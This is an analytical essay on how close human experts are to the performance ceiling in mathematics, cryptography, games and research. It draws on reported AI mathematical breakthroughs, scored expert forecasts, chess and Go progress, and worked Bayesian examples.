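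According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, also about a fifth. Finding a counterexample sometimes takes more searching than insight, so if AI were mainly good at finding them, people could still be close to the ceiling at proving general statements.

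### What mathematicians had expected

In July 2025, AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In a July 2025 comment reproduced by Willison (2025), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", 16 months before the proof arrived.

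Litt's comment was more careful than that quotation suggests. He was describing what the Olympiad results implied, and he added that some or all of the obstacles to AI research in mathematics might soon disappear. He had also bet in March 2025, at 3:1, that AI would not, by 2030, independently produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. At those odds, he would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him in February 2026 as expecting to lose the bet.

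Other experts were still sceptical a few weeks before OpenAI's release. In late August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", although they accepted that the models were producing results at the level of PhD researchers. They were discussing the short term and could not have tested OpenAI's internal model. Their essay may have fairly described the models they knew, but it was a poor guide to the next two months.

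*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from the website Proofs and Prompts, collected reactions in the first days after the release. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, found almost all the major open problems of the field on the list and had expected this to happen perhaps a year later. Tim Santens had considered the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". These reactions came after the event, so they are weaker evidence of earlier beliefs than Litt's bet.

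At least one mathematician was too optimistic about AI. In August 2026, Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that about 99% of current mathematical questions would be solved by the end of the year. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes this prediction as an extreme view. With less than a month left in the year, 68 of djbinder's 100 problems were not among those solved in the recent wave.

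Most of these statements were about when AI would become good at mathematics, so they are little evidence of how much better than people a mathematician could be. Someone could have believed in 2025 that human mathematicians had explored only a small part of what was provable, and still have bet with Litt.

Experts had also judged the difficulty of particular problems, and those judgements are closer to estimates of headroom. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, said of the October result on prime numbers that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the Riemann hypothesis. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the answer to a question about quantum computing that Aaronson had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007. It was the opposite of what most specialists, including Aaronson, had expected. Experts were right about another problem in the release, whether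 a computer with very little memory gains anything from random choices. OpenAI's model proved that it does not, and Aaronson writes that the answer had never been in serious doubt.

### What a fast solution shows about human headroom

Solving an open problem proves that the human frontier was below the ceiling on that problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls individual AI results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research. By itself this is a weak conclusion, since human mathematicians also surpass the previous frontier every year by solving open problems. The speed and number of solutions are more informative. If a few hours of computing can settle a problem that specialists had worked on for decades, the specialists were missing a solution that a better search could find.

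Specialists have worked much more on some open problems than on others. The mathematicians who contributed to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of open problems for testing AI, estimated how many people had seriously attempted each one. Their estimates ranged from 2–4 people to 50–100. If only three people have tried a problem, the fact that it remains unsolved is weak evidence about the limits of human ability. Paul Erdős left behind many such problems, and the status of 111 of them changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine. Somebody had solved a few of these years earlier without anyone updating the list. The 100 most-discussed problems are better evidence, because a problem that hundreds of papers mention has probably attracted many attempts.

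The solutions also suggest what people had lacked. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The paper on the zeros of the Riemann function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In both cases, people had the tools but nobody had combined them. The obstacle seems to have been limited human memory and time, since a mathematician can know only a few fields well, while a model can draw on all fields at once.

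Other proofs seem to contain ideas that were new to specialists. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. She called the central construction in the model's proof "alien craziness" and thought a more natural proof might exist. A proof that people find strange may use an approach they would not have tried, though Moshkovitz also found this one so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it.

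None of this measures the distance to the ceiling. The model failed on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, and nobody knows how many of those a better mathematician could solve in the same time. Some may have no proof short enough for any person or machine to find. Henry Wilton, who studies infinite groups, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems, and a different set could have produced a very different success rate.

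Matrix multiplication has a clearer scale for measuring headroom. A square matrix is a grid of numbers with n rows and n columns, and multiplying two of them by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Better methods take about n^ω, where ω is less than 3, and researchers try to lower ω. It cannot go below 2, because writing down the answer takes n² steps.

| Year | Proved upper bound on ω | Greatest possible distance to the ceiling |
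|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1 |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.8074 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.3755 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.3713 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the bound by only 0.0024 in total. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* found no sign of faster progress. OpenAI's release lowered the bound to 9/4 (listed in Fortnow's 2026 *OpenAI Math Collection*), a reduction about 50 times as large as all six combined. Human researchers had therefore been at least 0.12 from the ceiling when their progress had nearly stopped. The remaining distance could be anything from zero to 0.25.

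### Security margins in cryptography

Cryptographers have to act on judgements of headroom, because their systems must resist attacks that nobody has invented yet. For most practical systems, nobody has proved that breaking them is hard, so designers look at the best known attack, assume that future ones will be somewhat better, and choose keys long enough to leave a security margin for that improvement.

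A hypothetical encryption system shows how much depends on judging how far attacks can improve. Suppose the best known attack on a key of k bits takes 2^(k/2) steps, and the designers want an attacker to need 2^128. They choose k = 256. At a trillion steps per second, the attack would take about ten billion billion years. If somebody finds a method that takes only 2^(k/4) steps, breaking the same key would take 2^64 steps, or about seven months. A 512-bit key would have kept the original level of security, but longer keys make a system slower, so designers cannot protect against every conceivable improvement.

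On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have been there from the start. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

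In cryptography, according to the statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Survival is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on who has tried to break the system. If all the attackers learned the same techniques, it may have survived many versions of the same attempt. Similarly, in the chess ending of two bishops against a knight, the defence that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851 survived more than a century of human analysis and then failed against a computer.

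The companies are withholding the details, so outsiders cannot tell how large the error was. An attack that reduced the work from 2^128 steps to 2^120 would be 256 times faster but still impractical. Specialists might call that a weakness and still say the safety margin had been large enough. Outsiders also cannot tell from the announcement how often such judgements fail, because the companies did not say how many systems their models had failed to weaken.

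Attackers can also exploit software mistakes that have nothing to do with the underlying mathematics. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used software library for encrypted connections, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026. AI systems found at least 18 of the 39. Some of the increase may reflect how much money people spent looking. But security experts had examined the library for many years, and it still contained flaws that a more persistent search could find.

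### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Bets and remarks in the press come from whoever chose to speak. The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions more systematically in 2022, from 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. By the time of its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four questions about AI:

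| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single surprise doesn't show that a forecast was unreasonable, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about one time in 43, but the forecasters were surprised four times in the same direction.

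Multiplying the four probabilities would exaggerate how badly both groups did. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters would have given this combination of results a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the specialists about 1 in 500. But the questions were closely related, because improvements to language models raised the scores on all of them. The four results are therefore better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of progress than of four separate ones.

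The mistake was about timing. School students win gold medals at the Olympiad every year, so nobody could have thought this impossible. The benchmarks also used questions that people had already answered.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the AI results that experts always underestimate progress and to adjust their forecasts accordingly.

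Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical member's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although the specialists did better on AI. For AI forecasts a few years ahead, recent rates of improvement are therefore at least as good a starting point as an individual expert's opinion.

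### How quickly AI crossed the human range

If the best people are close to the ceiling, an improving program should slow down as it reaches them. The time that programs took to pass through the range of human ability is therefore relevant, though the dates below mostly cover only the upper part of that range:

| Task | Earlier level | Later level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Lost a match to Tinsley, 1992 | Much stronger than any person, 1996 | 4 years |
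| Go | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | Beat leading professionals 60–0, January 2017 | 15 months |
| Mathematics | Struggled with simple school word problems, about 2021 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | about 4 years |
| Mathematics | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 16 months |
| Forecasting world events | Clearly behind professionals, mid-2025 | About level with them, summer 2026 | about 1 year |

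In mathematics, AI took about four years to get from primary-school problems to the level of the best school students, and then much less time to solve problems that no professional had been able to solve. There is no sign of a pause at the human level. The steps are not equal, so we cannot infer from the dates that progress accelerated. The Riemann hypothesis is also a single problem, and a mathematician worked on it with the model.

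Chess provides a longer record on a single scale. Since 2013, years after programs overtook the world champion, Stockfish has gained about 675 Elo points on fixed hardware, or roughly 50 a year. This rate comes from 20,000 games between each new version and the same older one. At that pace, a program would take about 34 years to climb from 1200, a typical rating for a weak online amateur, to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882, and would then keep improving at the same rate.

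If a program crosses the range of human ability quickly, that shows only that the range is narrow compared with the program's speed of improvement. It doesn't indicate how much room remains above the best humans. Suppose that in some game beginners are rated 1000, champions 2000 and perfect play 2050. A program that improved by 1,000 points a year would go from beginner to champion in a year, then stop improving almost immediately because only 50 points remained.

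Progress can also slow at the human level when the ceiling is far away, if a program learns by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero avoided this by learning only from its own games, and a system that proves theorems can check its own attempts. Draughts, chess, Go and mathematics all allow this kind of practice, so we would least expect a pause there. Forecasting is a better test of whether progress pauses at the human level, because even a program that practises on old questions gets far less feedback. But programs have matched professional forecasters for too short a time to tell.

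### Updating on an expert's judgement

A simple calculation shows how much an expert's opinion about the ceiling should change a forecast. All the figures are invented. Suppose that in 30% of comparable fields the best people are near the ceiling, which might mean within 100 Elo points of perfect play. Experts in those fields say "near" 80% of the time. In the other 70% of fields, where people are not near the ceiling, experts still say "near" 50% of the time. Among 1,000 fields, that gives:

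- 300 × 0.8 = 240 fields where experts say "near" and are right
- 700 × 0.5 = 350 fields where experts say "near" and are wrong

When experts say people are near the ceiling, the probability that they are right is 240 / (240 + 350), or about 41%. This is only 11 percentage points above the initial 30%, because experts often say the same about fields with plenty of headroom. Their judgement is more informative when they say there is a long way to go. Experts say this in 60 fields where people are near the ceiling and 350 where people are not, so the probability that people are near the ceiling falls from 30% to about 15%.

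Other kinds of evidence move the estimate more because they would rarely look the same in both cases. A computer might solve part of a task exactly, as it has for chess endings and draughts, so that researchers can count people's errors in that part. A proved bound might put the ceiling just above the human record. Starting again from 30% each time, with further invented figures:

| Evidence | Probability of seeing it if people are near the ceiling | Probability of seeing it if they are not | Updated chance that people are near |
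|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say "near" | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| Experts say "not near" | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| People make almost no errors in the solved part | 90% | 30% | 56% |
| People make many errors in the solved part | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| A proof appears to put the ceiling just above the record | 40% | 2% | 90% |

The 30% in the third row allows for the possibility that people play the solved part unusually well. The 2% in the last row allows for a proof whose assumptions don't fit the real task. If we were certain the assumptions held, the probability would be 100%.

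Asking more experts may add very little if they share the same background. If two experts judged independently, both saying "near" would raise the probability from 30% to 52%. But if they had trained together and studied the same games, the second would usually repeat the first, and the probability would stay close to the 41% reached after one expert. Likewise, the judgements of a thousand cryptographers who know the same attacks should count as closer to one independent judgement than to a thousand.

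The result also depends on what "near" means. In the 2026 Go match, Shin Jinseo needed only two handicap stones to compete with KataGo, which might count as near, but he would have lost nearly every game without them. An expert asked about stones could therefore call the gap small when a forecaster interested in wins would call it large.

### From headroom to a date, a lead and a practical effect

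Forecasting superhuman capability by a certain date also requires the probability that someone will find a method in time, given that the headroom exists. Suppose this probability is 40% by 2030. Before the experts give their view, the forecast that AI will clearly surpass people by then would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. After they say "near", it would be 0.59 × 0.4, or about 24%. If a new technique then raised the 40% to 80%, the forecast would double to about 47%. In this example, the forecast depends much more on the state of AI research than on the experts' view of the ceiling.

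Litt and the 2022 forecasters erred mainly on this second probability, and long experience with a task may not help an expert much in estimating it.

The size of AI's lead must also be estimated separately, because headroom sets only a maximum and programs may stop anywhere below it. On matrix multiplication, the 2024 record left room to lower the exponent by at most 0.3713, and the AI result achieved about a third of that. The next improvement could come soon or take decades.

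Even a large lead may have little practical effect. OpenAI's release included a method for multiplying n-digit numbers faster than n log n, which Aaronson calls a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The new running time is about n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For numbers with a billion billion digits, this would reduce the running time by far less than one part in a billion, even if the new method had no extra overhead. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. The October result on prime numbers turns some fast but random methods of testing for primes into methods that always work, but the random ones were already good enough.

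In computer security, the practical effect has been larger but has still lagged behind discovery. The security company VulnCheck found that disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10%. Some of the difference may arise because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure. Much of it could also arise because many new discoveries are minor. In the data-transfer program cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI had the lowest severity rating.

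A small lead over human performance could also matter a great deal where one success is enough, as in breaking a widely used cipher, or where the same small gain applies to billions of transactions. The importance of headroom therefore depends on what people would do with the improvement.

### How much headroom open-ended work may have

Choosing a line of research, designing an institution or running a company has no list of legal moves and no agreed final score. The argument for large headroom in such work is that people never consider many of their options. A scientist can't survey every possible project the way a chess player can see every legal move, and so chooses among the few that come to mind. The October results suggest that many valuable combinations of existing ideas had been available for years. If mathematicians missed these combinations when thousands of trained people were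 looking for them and could recognise them, people have probably missed them more often in fields with fewer people and slower feedback.

Experts in these fields would also have trouble noticing their own headroom. A failed project shows them a mistake, but nothing shows them a much better project that nobody proposed. A manager may also make only a few comparable decisions in a career, far fewer than the games a Go professional can learn from.

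However, mathematics may be the exception because checking takes so little effort. A model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, whereas an economic policy can take ten years to show results and cannot be tried a thousand times. Much of what decides an outcome may also be unknowable when the decision is made, as in the dispute over irreducible error in forecasting. If a perfect decision-maker would choose the right project 60% of the time and the best people manage 55%, even an extremely intelligent machine could add at most five percentage points.

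Progress has not always been rapid in fields where results are easy to check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found no clear acceleration up to August 2026 in any of seven kinds of optimisation, all with results that anyone could measure. Gurobi, which sells software for planning and scheduling problems, reported speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four annual releases. Nobody had beaten the record in a well-known contest for compressing text since October 2023. These fields may be close to their ceilings, but the lack of clear acceleration is weak evidence for that. The bound for matrix multiplication, one of the seven, also showed no clear acceleration up to August 2026, and it fell by 0.12 two months later.

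Both arguments could be right about different parts of the same job. Headroom is likely to be larger in generating options and combining knowledge from distant fields than in predicting which option will succeed. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures should be, a skill that counts of solved problems do not measure.

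A research funder could test skill at choosing ideas separately from skill at generating them. To test choosing, it could give experts and AI systems the same 200 proposals, ask each to choose 20, fund both sets and have assessors judge the results ten years later without knowing who chose what. To test generating, it could ask both to write proposals and use a lottery to decide which it funds. If the AI did no better in the first trial but much better in the second, people would have been closer to the ceiling at choosing ideas than at generating them.
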